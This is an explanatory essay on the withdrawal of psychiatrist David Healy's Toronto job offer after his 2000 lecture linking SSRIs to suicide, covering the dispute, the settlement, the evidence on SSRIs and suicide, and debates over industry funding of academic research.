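# David Healy's Withdrawn Toronto Appointment: Industry Funding, Academic Independence and AI Safety Research

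## What happened in Toronto, 1998 to 2002

In December 2000 the University of Toronto and the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), a psychiatric hospital in Toronto, withdrew a joint job offer to David Healy, a psychiatrist at the University of Wales. A week earlier Healy had said in a lecture at the hospital that Prozac and similar antidepressants can lead to suicide. Prozac's maker, Eli Lilly, was a major donor to the hospital. The hospital denied that Lilly or its money had any part in the decision. Healy sued, and the two sides settled in April 2002 before any court ruled.

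### Healy, the drugs and the job

Healy directed the North Wales Department of Psychological Medicine and had written a history of antidepressants for Harvard University Press. Since 1991 he had argued in medical journals that some of these drugs make some patients suicidal. He was concerned about the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which doctors prescribe mainly for depression and anxiety. They include Prozac (fluoxetine), Zoloft (sertraline) and Paxil (paroxetine). Serotonin is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The cell that releases it normally takes much of it back, but SSRIs block this reuptake, so more serotonin stays in the gap between the cells.

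Depression raises the risk of suicide, so a patient's death on Prozac (fluoxetine) cannot by itself show whether the illness or the drug was to blame. Healy relied on two kinds of evidence that partly avoid this problem. In *Conflicting Interests in Toronto*, Healy (2002) recalls two patients whom he and two colleagues described in 1991. Both became suicidal within weeks of starting fluoxetine, recovered when they stopped, and became suicidal again on another antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Later he gave 20 staff from his own psychiatric unit two weeks on sertraline and two weeks on reboxetine, a drug that acts on a different chemical system, in random order. Two of them became seriously suicidal on sertraline. Because the volunteers were healthy, depression was not an obvious explanation, but a group of 20 is far too small to show how common the reaction is. The evidence also concerns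 suicidality (suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts), not completed suicide.

Healy prescribed SSRIs himself, had promoted sertraline as the preferred SSRI at his hospital, and consulted and lectured for drug companies. From 1997 he also gave expert evidence in lawsuits against SSRI manufacturers.

CAMH is a teaching hospital of the University of Toronto, and Times Higher Education described it in 2001 as mainly publicly funded. The job would have made Healy clinical director of the hospital's Mood and Anxiety Disorders Program and a professor of psychiatry at the university. An affiliation agreement between the two institutions committed them to "freedom of inquiry and rational discussion".

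This arrangement caused much of the later argument. A hospital choosing a clinical director can reasonably ask whether the staff will follow that person. Academic freedom protects a professor from losing a post or being punished for research, teaching or public statements. Healy's critics at the hospital talked mostly about the directorship, and his defenders mostly about the chair.

### From first approach to lecture

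Healy says he was first approached towards the end of 1998. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which later took up his case, described most of the next steps in a letter to the university's president. According to CAUT (2001), Healy visited for three days in July 1999, and Paul Garfinkel, then chair of the psychiatry department, wrote to him warmly in August. On 28 January 2000 Sidney Kennedy, who headed the hospital's mood and anxiety division, sent an offer covering both halves of the job, provided that Healy obtained an Ontario medical licence. Kennedy expected him to bring "an important line of critical inquiry". On 1 May the university's vice-provost confirmed that the federal government had approved the offer, and the university hired an immigration lawyer for the family. The hospital's formal offer, for a renewable five-year term, followed on 17 August. David Goldbloom,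 the physician-in-chief, was one of the two people who signed it.

The sources differ on when Healy accepted the job. His 2002 article says early 2000, whereas a report in CAUT's Bulletin says September 2000, after the formal offer. He may have agreed informally to Kennedy's letter and then formally to Goldbloom's. On either date, he had accepted well before the lecture. This mattered legally because the hospital always described its decision as rescinding an offer, while Healy called it a broken contract.

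At the end of November, Healy flew to Toronto for a two-day colloquium marking the psychiatry department's 75th anniversary. The day before it began, by his own account, he interviewed a candidate for a post in his future program, discussed decorating his office, and went over moving expenses with Goldbloom. He also mentioned his court work on SSRIs, which did not seem to trouble Goldbloom.

### The lecture of 30 November 2000

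The text of the lecture is public because Healy gave it, along with letters and emails, to Bruce Charlton, who posted the collection online in October 2001. Charlton openly acknowledges this source in *The David Healy Affair* (2001). The collection includes hostile letters as well as friendly ones, but one party to the dispute supplied them. The lecture text also leaves out tone and asides.

*Psychopharmacology & the Government of the Self*, Healy's lecture, is mostly history. It begins with a photograph of the Paris psychiatrists who discovered in the early 1950s that chlorpromazine calms psychosis. Sixteen years later, students occupied the psychiatry department at Tokyo University, and others ransacked the office of Jean Delay, the head of the Paris group. The protesters called the new drugs chemical straitjackets. Healy thought the protesters were wrong to deny that madness exists but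 right to sense that psychiatry had become part of how societies govern people.

Healy then discussed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements identified in 1960 as a side effect of antipsychotics. He said psychiatrists blamed the disease rather than the drugs until 1974, when a manufacturer settled a first lawsuit for more than $1 million. He added that they had since responded the same way to suicides among patients taking SSRIs.

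Healy argued that drug companies had won, rather than the psychiatrists or the protesters, because a company selling a prescription-only medicine needs to persuade comparatively few people. In some of his harshest remarks, he said that very high doses of antipsychotics might have injured as many brains as psychosurgery ever did. He also said that British hospitals were detaining patients at three times the rate of 50 years earlier and admitting them at 15 times the rate, which he thought should not happen if the treatments really worked.

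He then turned to the evidence for the drugs. Most trials of fluoxetine and sertraline had failed to detect any effect, he said, but he blamed the way trials measure improvement, since clinicians could see the drugs working. He was more critical of how research was published. "A significant proportion of the scientific literature is now ghost written," he told the audience, meaning that someone other than the named academic had written it. He said companies left many trials unreported when the results did not suit them and reported others several times, so a reviewer could not tell how many trials there had been.

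Healy gave no figure for ghostwriting in the lecture. In his 2002 article, he estimated that it might account for up to half of the literature on drug treatment, at least in psychiatry. He based this on his own unpublished review, in which half of a set of review articles had company authors or had appeared in journal supplements. This is weak evidence, because an academic can write a supplement article without a ghostwriter.

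Healy made the comparison with tobacco near the end. He argued that prescription-only rules depend on trusting doctors to get information about hazards from manufacturers on their patients' behalf. Lawyers had apparently advised tobacco companies not to research the dangers of smoking because it would increase their legal liability, and some of the same lawyers now advised drug companies. If a drug company received similar advice, Healy said, prescription would become a means of harming patients "with legal impunity". He put this as a conditional and cited no document showing that a drug company had received such advice, though he went on to say that companies "appeared to be advised" in this way.

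Healy then discussed Prozac in a single paragraph of a long talk. "I happen to believe that Prozac and other SSRIs can lead to suicide," he said. He added that the drugs "may have been responsible for 1 death for every day" that Prozac had been on the North American market. He expected many listeners to disagree because they had not seen the information he had. But he said they would have to accept that nobody had carried out a study designed to settle the controversy since it began.

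Healy did not state a total. Prozac went on sale in the United States in January 1988, and there were 4,718 days from the start of that month to the day of the lecture, so one death a day comes to roughly 4,700 deaths. His wording is loose, because "these drugs" refers to the whole class, while the count of days is based only on Prozac. He also did not explain how he derived the rate, so his audience could not check it.

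A small risk can produce a number this large if enough people take a drug. Healy gave a hypothetical example the following June in the CBC television documentary *Hard to Swallow* (2001). If Prozac led one user in 1,000 to suicide, the trade-off might seem acceptable to a single patient, but 50,000 people would die among 50 million users. He said this figure might be higher than the true toll.

More than 200 people heard the lecture, by Healy's count, and the audience's feedback forms rated it highest of the day for content.

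### Withdrawal and protest

Goldbloom disliked the lecture and told Healy so the same evening, as both men later confirmed. Healy remembered him as livid, and said Goldbloom expected people to leave believing that Lilly had known its drug could cause suicide. The text of the lecture does not make that claim.

Healy left for New York, where he was to give the same lecture at Cornell's medical school. On Monday 4 December Goldbloom emailed him to say that he and Kennedy needed to speak with him by phone. Healy, who was travelling, proposed the following Monday. Goldbloom replied that the matter was somewhat urgent and that email was his second choice, then withdrew the job by email. He wrote that Healy and the post were "not a good fit" and that the lecture had "solidified" this view.

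That email was most likely sent on Thursday 7 December, the date given both in CAUT's letter and by Goldbloom (2001), who sent it. CAUT's Bulletin gives the day as Wednesday. In a letter to the hospital two months later, Healy (2001) wrote that he found the message on 8 December, when he got home to Wales.

Healy later said that his first instinct was to keep quiet. But he was about to testify in an American lawsuit over Paxil and expected the manufacturer's lawyers to ask him about Toronto. On 15 February 2001 he wrote to the chair of the hospital's ethics committee. The chair of the board of trustees replied instead, and Healy thought the reply dismissive. Goldbloom wrote in April that he had repeatedly offered to talk and Healy had not accepted.

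Healy turned to CAUT, which wrote to the university's president, Robert Birgeneau, on 29 March. CAUT was most concerned that Healy had lost a job over something he said in an academic talk, and the possible link to Lilly's donations intensified that concern. Birgeneau answered on 18 April that no drug company had influenced the decision, that the hospital and not the university had made it, and that CAUT's concerns were groundless.

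In a second letter, on 30 April, CAUT (2001) conceded that the denial about Lilly "may well be true" but said that this did not answer the complaint. Healy would have lost his post over the content of a lecture whether a company had applied pressure, an official had worried about offending a donor, or nobody had considered the industry. CAUT could therefore press its charge without proving anything about Lilly. The Globe and Mail had broken the story in mid-April, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, and the British press followed. In July CAUT's two leaders, Booth and Turk (2001), asked Birgeneau for a meeting for the third time and called the case one of the gravest violations of academic freedom in their organisation's history.

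In September, twenty-seven senior figures in Healy's own field, psychopharmacology (the study of drugs that act on the mind), signed a letter of protest to Birgeneau. They included two Nobel laureates, Julius Axelrod and Arvid Carlsson, and former presidents of the leading American professional bodies. According to CAUT's *Physicians Protest Treatment of David Healy*, they called his treatment "an affront to the standards of free speech and academic freedom". They asked the university and the hospital to restore the offer and apologise. Healy noted that some signatories disagreed with him about SSRIs and suicide but still thought he had treated the subject scientifically. This is reasonable evidence that specialists regarded the lecture as legitimate debate, but not that his estimate of the deaths was sound.

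### The lawsuit and the settlement

On 24 September 2001 Healy's lawyer, Peter Rosenthal, announced a lawsuit against the hospital, the university, Garfinkel (by then the hospital's chief executive) and David Naylor, the dean of medicine. The suit made three claims and sought up to C$9.4 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Rejected lecturer is suing Toronto* (2001).

- **Breach of contract:** Healy had accepted the job, and the institutions had ended the agreement on their own. He wanted the post back or damages for the lost income.
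- **Libel:** in defending the decision, officials had damaged his name as a scientist and a doctor, for example by saying that he held extreme views at odds with the published evidence.
- **Violation of academic freedom:** the institutions had a duty to protect free scholarly debate, Healy was entitled to rely on it, and they had punished him for a lecture.

Rosenthal told reporters that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever brought the third claim, breach of academic freedom, before a Canadian court (*Press Conference Transcript*, 2001). Academic freedom normally rests on employment agreements and university policy, and a win would have given scholars a separate right to sue. Healy said he was suing partly to find out what had happened on 30 November and in the days after it. He promised to put any damages for the breach of academic freedom, and any punitive damages, into a fund to promote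 academic freedom. Birgeneau said that everyone was blaming the university for something one of its hospitals had done, though he added that he would have handled the matter differently.

The case never reached judgment. After mediation, the parties issued a joint statement on 26 April 2002. In it, the university said it would appoint Healy a visiting professor in the faculty of medicine and underscored its "support for free expression of critical views", as quoted in CAUT's *'A Complete Vindication' for David Healy*. Healy accepted assurances that drug companies had played no role in either institution's decision, a concession that TES's *Toronto settles in academic freedom battle* (2002) also reported. The statement also recorded that he still believed the hospital had withdrawn his clinical post because of the lecture.

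The settlement was less than the "complete vindication" CAUT called it, because Healy got neither the directorship nor the five-year professorship that went with it. *Healy vs. University of Toronto* (Fiddaman, 2002) reproduces a news agency report that the visiting post would bring him to Toronto for one week a year over several years. Many of the other terms stayed confidential. The hospital and the university did not prove their account either. Healy accepted their assurances as part of the settlement, and no court ruled on the contract, the alleged libels or the new claim about academic freedom.

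At a news conference that May, Healy said his views on SSRIs had not changed at all. He said he had settled partly because he wanted to keep speaking about ghostwriting and the selective release of trial data. While the lawsuit lasted, people could dismiss whatever he said as a tactic in his dispute with the university.

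## Why the offer was withdrawn: three accounts and the evidence

The lawsuit ended in a settlement, so nobody involved had to explain the decision in court. CAMH, Healy and CAUT had each given an account of it in 2001, and all three tied the withdrawal to the day of the lecture. They disagreed about what had gone wrong that day and whether it could justify withdrawing the offer.

### The three accounts

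The Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (2001) made its case most fully in the letter that Goldbloom sent Healy on 20 April. The search committee, which Goldbloom co-chaired, knew Healy's views on fluoxetine when it chose him, and some members already doubted that he suited the directorship. Goldbloom wrote that the lecture then alarmed the people who would have worked with him. He listed three "seemingly casual statements": that thousands of people had killed themselves because of fluoxetine, that antipsychotics essentially did more harm than good, and that hospital admissions were rising. Colleagues found these remarks scientifically irresponsible, and Goldbloom thought nobody could lead a clinical program without their respect. He also had a good argument against the suspicion about Lilly, which was that the hospital already knew what Healy thought of fluoxetine and would not have offered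 him the job if it had feared the company's reaction.

Healy drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He reasoned that if the hospital had known his views all along, it could hardly have dropped him for repeating them, so something else must have happened that day. He told Goldbloom that the most likely explanation was "considerable pressure" on 30 November. James Coyne, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and one of Healy's fiercest critics, quotes this reply in *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005). He found it hard to reconcile with Healy's later statements that he had never accused Lilly of intervening. But in the same letter, Healy also said he had never suggested that anyone from Lilly contacted CAMH. He thought pressure could come through third parties without the company contacting the hospital.

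CAUT needed to prove much less, because its complaint about academic freedom did not depend on who had wanted the offer withdrawn. The university's faculty association agreed and filed a notice that the university had broken the academic freedom clause in their agreement. Their argument rested on one factual claim, that the lecture led to the withdrawal, and Goldbloom had conceded at least part of that in his December email.

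### The timing and Charles Nemeroff

Charles Nemeroff, who chaired the psychiatry department at Emory University and consulted for a dozen drug companies, also spoke at the Toronto colloquium. He and Healy had clashed four months earlier at a conference in Cambridge, where Healy was presenting his study of healthy volunteers. Healy told CBC that Nemeroff had warned him his career would be destroyed if he kept presenting such results. A doctor who witnessed the exchange wrote to CBC that Nemeroff had called the drug companies ruthless towards academics who linked Prozac to suicide. In his 2002 article, Healy acknowledged that someone could have taken the advice as paternalistic, though it had not felt that way to him. Nemeroff refused CBC's request for an interview.

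Healy (2008) writes in *Academic Stalking and Brand Fascism* that he gathered Nemeroff had told members of the university on 30 November that hiring him would be a mistake. He also understood that Nemeroff told colleagues in New York the next morning that Healy had lost the job. If so, someone had made the decision before the search committee considered it. Goldbloom denied this, writing that CAMH decided the following week, after hearing from the search committee, senior management and the chair of psychiatry, and that Nemeroff took no part. He wrote that if Nemeroff had told anyone on 1 December that the offer would be withdrawn, Nemeroff had the facts wrong.

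Healy was not at the New York meeting, so his evidence is second-hand. His wording also changed. In February 2001 he had written that Nemeroff said the offer was about to be withdrawn. That is a prediction, and it fits CAMH's dates better. CBC found a scientist who had heard Nemeroff attack Healy at that meeting, but did not report that the scientist heard anything about the job.

Nemeroff's lawyer gave some support to both sides. According to CBC, the lawyer said that the centre asked Nemeroff for his opinion of Healy on the day of the lecture and that he gave it. Healy's 2002 article reports that the lawyer also said Nemeroff came away with the impression that choices had been made there and then. McIlroy (2001) reported in *Under siege in the ivory tower*, in the Globe and Mail, that CAMH confirmed consulting Nemeroff but denied that the conversation had anything to do with the decision.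 Garfinkel told CBC that Nemeroff's opinion had played a minor role, if any. He thought he had learned of the friction between Healy and Nemeroff around when CAMH withdrew the job.

Both versions of the timing could be nearly right. Senior staff may have decided on the Thursday evening and taken the formal steps the following week. That would explain why Goldbloom was asking for an urgent phone call by Monday and would not wait another week, although he said he had hurried to spare Healy and his family. Healy had emailed Kennedy the text of the lecture over the weekend, so the committee could have read it before deciding, but it is not known whether anyone did.

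Goldbloom's claim of unanimity also does not establish how anyone had voted in December. He wrote in April, after the press had been attacking the hospital for a week, that the search committee "unanimously holds the view" that withdrawing the offer was right. McIlroy spoke to four researchers who disagreed with the decision but would not give their names because they feared for their laboratories or their funding. Four anonymous accounts cannot show what most of Healy's future colleagues thought, but they do show that public silence at CAMH and the medical school was poor evidence of agreement.

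### What Healy said and what CAMH attributed to him

Goldbloom's "thousands" of deaths is a fair inference from the daily rate Healy gave in the lecture. Garfinkel's number is much harder to defend. He told CBC that it could frighten people away from treatment "if you said 30,000 people had killed themselves" on SSRIs. This was a hypothetical, but he was answering a question about Healy's views, and many viewers probably thought the figure was Healy's. At one death a day, 30,000 deaths would take 82 years. Garfinkel also acknowledged to CMAJ that he had neither attended the lecture nor heard a recording.

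The remark about antipsychotics is not in Healy's text either. His comparison with psychosurgery came closest, but he also called the discovery of chlorpromazine crucial to modern psychiatry, and he never weighed the total harm from antipsychotics against their total benefit. When CBC's reporter pointed out that Healy denied making the claim, Garfinkel replied that a number of people had told him Healy "essentially said that", and a listener might well have left with that impression.

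Goldbloom reported the point about hospital admissions accurately. But Healy says that during his recruitment visits to Toronto he had presented research on how poorly mental health services were doing, so the point can hardly have been a surprise.

Healy and Garfinkel disagreed about whether anything in the lecture was new. Healy told CBC that he had published or said all of it before, while Garfinkel told CMAJ that the statements were "more extreme" than Healy's earlier ones. Garfinkel's claim has some support. In an article published that spring, quoted by Coyne, Healy had written that Prozac can "trigger suicidality". In the lecture he spoke of completed suicides and gave a daily rate, without showing where it came from. A search committee that had read the article would not have known about the rate. But the usual response to an unsupported number is to ask for the calculation, and nothing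 in Goldbloom's letter suggests that anyone at CAMH did.

### Lilly's money and the Hastings Center

Lilly had given $1.5 million towards CAMH's $10 million capital appeal. McIlroy reported that it also funded $1.3 million of research at the centre in 2000–01 under a formal collaboration. Garfinkel told CBC that only 18% of the hospital's research funding came from industry, that this share was steady, and that he might be "quite concerned" if it rose to 30%. CBC found that the share was 52% in the mood and anxiety program that Healy was to run.

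A hospital-wide average can conceal this because industry money is concentrated in the programs whose patients take the companies' products. Suppose the mood program, with 52% of its funding from industry, accounted for a fifth of CAMH's research budget. The hospital-wide average would be 18% if the other programs together got just 9.5% of their funding from industry. Garfinkel's figure was reassuring about the hospital as a whole, but not about the mood program. Both percentages cover all drug companies, so they don't show how much the program depended on Lilly.

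James Turk, CAUT's executive director, thought this dependence explained the decision. He told CBC that people at the hospital and the university had worried that a well-known critic of the industry "might get in the way of fundraising". This would be indirect donor influence, in which a donor's money affects an institution's decisions although the donor has asked for nothing. Garfinkel denied that any donor had ever affected an offer or its withdrawal. CAMH staff were visiting Lilly's headquarters in Indianapolis on the day of the lecture, and he said nobody there had contacted Toronto about it, even by phone, but he could not be completely certain that Healy's name never came up there.

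The best evidence for Turk's theory comes from another institution. In spring 2000 the journal of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, published five essays on Prozac. According to Healy, the other four authors accepted that the drug was very effective and differed over who should have it. Healy argued that it was not particularly effective and seemed so largely because negative trials went unreported. Lilly then withdrew its annual gift of $25,000 to the center, complaining of "information that was biased and scientifically unfounded". The center had Healy's article reviewed again and did not apologise.

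An administrator who knew about the Hastings episode would have had good reason to think that employing Healy might cost money. Goldbloom wrote that when CAMH withdrew the offer, he had not read the article or heard Healy's claim about Lilly's response. If that is right, the episode cannot have frightened him, at least. But his account also weakens his argument that a hospital afraid of Lilly would never have hired Healy, because the hospital may not have known what there was to fear. According to CMAJ's summary, the Guardian suggested that CAMH had not appreciated the risk until somebody explained it. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to confirm this.

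Healy later obtained internal documents from Lilly's British office. He reprints one in which someone noted after a talk, "Lesson no sponsor if Healy present in future." So at least one person there thought Lilly should withhold sponsorship if he was present, although the note concerns a meeting and does not mention Toronto. Healy says Lilly had earlier invited him to consult for it, after his early writing on Prozac and suicidality.

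Carl Elliott, a bioethicist who helped to organise the Hastings issue, concluded that it was "impossible to know" whether any company had influenced the decision in Toronto. In a passage that Coyne quotes, he asked whether fear of losing future corporate money should count as influence. It should, but such fear leaves no evidence unless someone admits to it or writes it down. A trial might have produced that evidence.

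### Healy's own ties to industry

Goldbloom replied to the charge about Lilly with a charge about Healy's own ties to industry. Healy had accepted travel or research support from several drug companies, among them Pharmacia and Upjohn, which made reboxetine. Reboxetine competed with the SSRIs, and Healy had written an article saying that more patients got better on it than on fluoxetine. According to the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, the article grew out of a talk at a symposium sponsored by reboxetine's manufacturer and appeared in a journal supplement that the manufacturer paid for. In his Hastings essay, Healy had criticised drug companies for sponsoring such symposia and supplements.

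Goldbloom also accused Healy of inconsistency. Healy had written in one place that nobody had been able to show that Prozac worked in "classic depressive disorders", and in another that it might be extremely effective for some patients. Both statements can be true if Prozac helps some people and not others, which was roughly Healy's position. The complaint about the supplement is harder to answer.

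Coyne went further and thought it "distinctly plausible" that a lucrative arrangement involving reboxetine had gone wrong in Toronto and that Healy had become less useful to CAMH. The dates do not support this, because by Coyne's own account the US regulator rejected reboxetine in May 2001, five months after Healy lost the job. Coyne is more persuasive on disclosure. Healy was a paid expert witness against SSRI manufacturers, and the editor of the Hastings journal told Coyne that the journal would probably have noted this beside the article. In a later paper Healy listed ties to 16 companies, and Coyne objected that such a long list does not help readers see which tie matters.

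Healy answered that he was not aware of ever concealing his links to Pharmacia. Toronto had first approached him at a meeting the company sponsored, and he thought such links "may well have looked attractive" to the university. On CBC he said that industry money "does bias you" and that he and Garfinkel could only hope their bias was small. In his 2008 chapter he also alleged that Coyne had consulted for drug companies, including Lilly. If true, this would not weaken Coyne's points about disclosure.

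Readers have reason to check Healy's claims about SSRIs carefully because he took industry money. But that money does little to explain the withdrawal, because CAMH did not give his industry ties as a reason for it. Goldbloom mentioned those ties to argue that people can take a company's money without becoming beholden to it.

### The evidence on SSRIs and suicide

Two of the 20 volunteers in Healy's own study became suicidal. That is 10%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Coyne objected that the study had no placebo group and that the volunteers were Healy's subordinates, who probably knew what he expected to find. Healy replied that the volunteers were not his employees and that reboxetine served as the comparison.

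Healy's other main argument used trial data that Khan, Warner and Brown had published in 2000, covering five newer antidepressants, two of them SSRIs. Khan and his colleagues had found no difference in suicide rates between drug and placebo. Healy combined suicides with suicide attempts, then removed both suicides and five of the attempts from the placebo group. He said these had happened while patients were coming off earlier medication, before they were properly on placebo.

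| Group | Patients | Suicides and attempts | Rate | Drug rate divided by this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer antidepressants | 12,897 | 27 + 90 = 117 | 0.91% | – |
| Placebo, all events | 3,079 | 2 + 14 = 16 | 0.52% | 1.7 |
| Placebo, after Healy's exclusions | 3,079 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0.29% | 3.1 |

Excluding seven of the 133 events is therefore enough to raise the ratio from 1.7 to 3.1. The exclusions are reasonable in principle, because a placebo cannot have caused an act that came before it. But readers have to trust that Healy sorted the events correctly and applied the same test to the patients on drugs. Coyne complained that Healy had described his method too vaguely for anyone to repeat it. The raw counts also do not adjust for how long each group was followed, and patients who stay in a trial longer have more time to come to harm.

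Healy's evidence had mixed results in American courts. In June 2001 a jury found against the maker of Paxil after he testified, and the award was $6.4 million. In *Miller v. Pfizer*, a case about a teenager's suicide on Zoloft, the judge excluded his testimony after hearing from independent experts. Coyne reports that she found "glaring and overwhelming" flaws in his methods.

Better evidence came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In March 2004 it told the makers of ten antidepressants to warn of a possible increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to the McGill Reporter's *Just a spoonful of marketing* (2004). The agency then pooled 24 short trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and no one in the trials died by suicide. That October the FDA ordered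 a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for all antidepressants.

In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults, after its pooled trials showed that the effect depends heavily on age. For every 1,000 patients treated, antidepressants produced about 14 extra cases of suicidality among those under 18 and 5 extra among those aged 18 to 24. They produced about 1 fewer case among those aged 25 to 64 and about 6 fewer among those 65 and older.

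Garfinkel told CBC in 2001 that there was "no causal scientific link" and no valid evidence that the drugs cause suicide. These results show that he turned out to be wrong about suicidality in young people, since a difference between randomly assigned groups is the standard evidence of cause. The trials provide very little evidence about completed suicide because so few people died in them. In older adults, the drugs reduced suicidality on average, but an average can hide a minority whom the drugs harm, and Healy had always said that the danger was to a minority.

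"Scientifically irresponsible" therefore poorly describes his belief that SSRIs can make some patients suicidal. He had some evidence for it in 2000, and the FDA accepted a version of it for young people within four years. The phrase better fits his unexplained estimate of one death a day, which the later trials cannot confirm. CAMH also worried, legitimately, that alarming talk might keep depressed people from getting treatment. Healy acknowledged this argument in his 2002 article and thought the answer was to warn and monitor patients.

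### Why academic freedom does not depend on being right

CAUT's complaint would stand even if the later trials had gone against Healy. In November 2000 nobody could be sure who was right. If scholars kept their posts only when their claims proved true, employers would have to guess in advance which claims were true, and they would mostly guess in favour of accepted opinion. Academic freedom has limits. Universities judge competence whenever they hire, and academic freedom does not protect a researcher who invents data, but one unsupported estimate in a long lecture is a much smaller fault than that.

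CAMH's better defence is that a hospital needs a clinical leader its staff will follow, which is true even if they misjudged Healy. But this applies only to the directorship, and Healy lost the professorship too. Birgeneau told CAUT that the university had no choice because the hospital was paying for the position and had made the decision. Goldbloom argued that Healy's academic freedom was intact because he had since been back to Toronto as a guest speaker. That would make academic freedom a very weak protection, since a university could respect it and still take away a professor's job over what he said in a lecture.

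## What universities should do about industry money

Arthur Schafer, a philosopher who directed an ethics centre at the University of Manitoba, drew the most radical lesson from the case, that universities should stop taking research money from companies. He defended this policy, which he called sequestration, in *Biomedical conflicts of interest* (2004), basing his argument on two Toronto cases, Healy's and that of Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in blood diseases at the city's Hospital for Sick Children. Under the usual alternative, disclosure and management, universities accept the money, declare it and limit its influence with rules.

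### The Olivieri case

Olivieri treated patients with thalassemia, an inherited disease that often requires regular transfusions, which load the organs with iron. In the early 1990s she was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes iron from the body. In 1993 she and a colleague signed a contract with the drug company Apotex for a randomized trial. The contract let Apotex control the communication of trial data during the trial and for a year afterward, and university policy allowed this. A committee of inquiry that CAUT commissioned later reconstructed the case from hundreds of documents.

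In early 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect. Apotex disagreed and described the dispute as a scientific one. The hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had to tell her patients. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both her trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told anyone. In 1997 she identified a possible second risk, worsening liver fibrosis, and told patients and regulators despite further warnings. Apotex later alleged that she had violated the trial protocols, which she denied. A review set up by the hospital found that she had failed to report the second risk properly, but CAUT's committee concluded that the review relied on incorrect testimony.

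The evidence of company pressure is much more direct here than in Healy's case. Apotex stopped the trials and threatened legal action, but nobody has shown that Lilly even contacted CAMH about Healy. Apotex had also agreed in principle in 1998 to give the university $20 million, plus $10 million for its teaching hospitals. In 1999, the university's president wrote to the Prime Minister at Apotex's request to ask for a delay to drug patent changes that would have cost the company money, and the president later apologised.

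The committee found that neither the university nor the hospital had supported Olivieri effectively, but the reason is less clear. Many people suspected it was the donation, but they were inferring a motive from the money, just as Turk did with Lilly's gifts to CAMH.

### Schafer's argument

Schafer set out his reasoning for general readers in CAUT's *Bad Rx Big Pharma Medical Research*, shortly before the paper appeared in print. It has four steps:

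1. A sponsor's money biases research in the sponsor's favour, and large gifts make universities and hospitals reluctant to offend the donor.
2. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, because the wish to please a sponsor can be unconscious.
3. Disclosure and rules do not remove the bias. Disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and institutions that compete for industry money ignore the rules.
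4. Universities owe their first duty to truth and public safety, so they should refuse the money, and taxpayers should fund the research.

Schafer returned to the second step in a chapter of *Universities at Risk*, which also includes Healy's 2008 essay. According to the book's introduction, which the Harry Crowe Foundation has posted online, he did not accuse researchers of knowingly corrupting their work. This makes his case harder to answer, because a researcher's sincere denial is no evidence that the work is unbiased.

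To support the third step, Schafer compared researchers with judges. Nobody would let a judge take payments from a company with a case before the court, even if the judge disclosed them. The comparison works well for people who weigh others' evidence, such as those who write treatment guidelines. It is weaker for researchers who collect data, because if they publish all of it, others can check their work.

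Healy's case adds little to the first step of the argument. Schafer wrote that Healy lost his post after warning that Prozac was overprescribed, which is a loose description of a lecture about suicide and hidden trial data. The evidence that Lilly's money affected CAMH's decision is circumstantial, so the argument has to rely on broader research into sponsorship.

### Whether sponsorship changes results

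Schafer relied partly on a 1998 study in which Stelfox and colleagues examined articles about calcium-channel blockers, a class of blood-pressure drugs. They classified each author's position on the drugs' safety as supportive, neutral or critical, and looked separately at the author's financial ties. Of the supportive authors, 96% had ties to a manufacturer of the drugs, compared with 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critical ones.

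These figures do not mean that 96% of authors with ties were supportive, and more than a third of the critics had ties too. As Schafer acknowledged, companies might have sought out authors who already liked their products. Authors with ties to makers of competing drugs were less critical than authors with no ties, so loyalty to one sponsor's product cannot fully explain the difference.

Schafer also cited a meta-analysis by Joel Lexchin and colleagues, which covered many drugs and diseases over at least two decades. They found that industry-funded research was significantly more likely to favour the industry's products. Part of this difference could be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

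Other findings are harder to explain that way. According to *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, observational studies have found that researchers with financial conflicts are more likely to choose comparison treatments that make a drug look better, report only some outcomes, and leave completed trials unpublished. They are also more likely to draw conclusions that their own results do not support, which a company's skill at picking good drugs cannot explain. According to the paper, no known systematic review had quantified the overall risk. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, judged that there was substantial evidence of systematic bias from commercial sponsorship at every stage of research.

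Schafer thought unpublished trials were the most plausible cause. In his hypothetical example, researchers run 20 studies of a drug, of which 6 are favourable and 14 are not, and 12 of the unfavourable ones are never published. A doctor who reads every published study finds six favourable and two unfavourable, so 75% of the published results are favourable, compared with 30% of all the results. The doctor would be misled even if every published study were accurate and fully disclosed its funding. A public register of all trials would help more than disclosure here, because it would show that 12 were missing.

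There is less evidence about institutions, which matter more for Healy's case. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* reviews 48 publications, all of which discuss direct financial interests but only 17 of which discuss indirect ones. One of its examples is the gene-therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger took part. The University of Pennsylvania, which ran the trial, and the sponsor both stood to gain if it succeeded. Such cases show that an institution can have a stake in a result, but not how often that stake changes whom it hires.

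### Keeping the money under rules

Healy told the Independent that he did not oppose industry funding and thought it unrealistic to expect universities to do without it (Hodges, 2001, *A Faustian pact or a marriage of convenience?*). He wanted universities to be clear about what they would and would not accept along with the money. David Weatherall, an Oxford physician who had lobbied for Olivieri, told the same newspaper that contracts should leave scientists free to reveal safety concerns and that universities should support scientists facing lawsuits meant to silence them.

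The committee that investigated Olivieri's case did not recommend a ban either, and accepted that many trials need industrial sponsors. It wanted universities and hospitals to prohibit any contract that restricts researchers from communicating risks, and it wanted ethics boards to check the contracts. The ethics board at the Hospital for Sick Children had approved both of Olivieri's trials without looking at their contracts.

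Better contracts would have helped Olivieri, but probably not enough. She found the first risk in data from a long-term study whose contract had no confidentiality clause, and Apotex threatened her anyway. Besides a contract that let her speak, she needed a university and a hospital that would support her.

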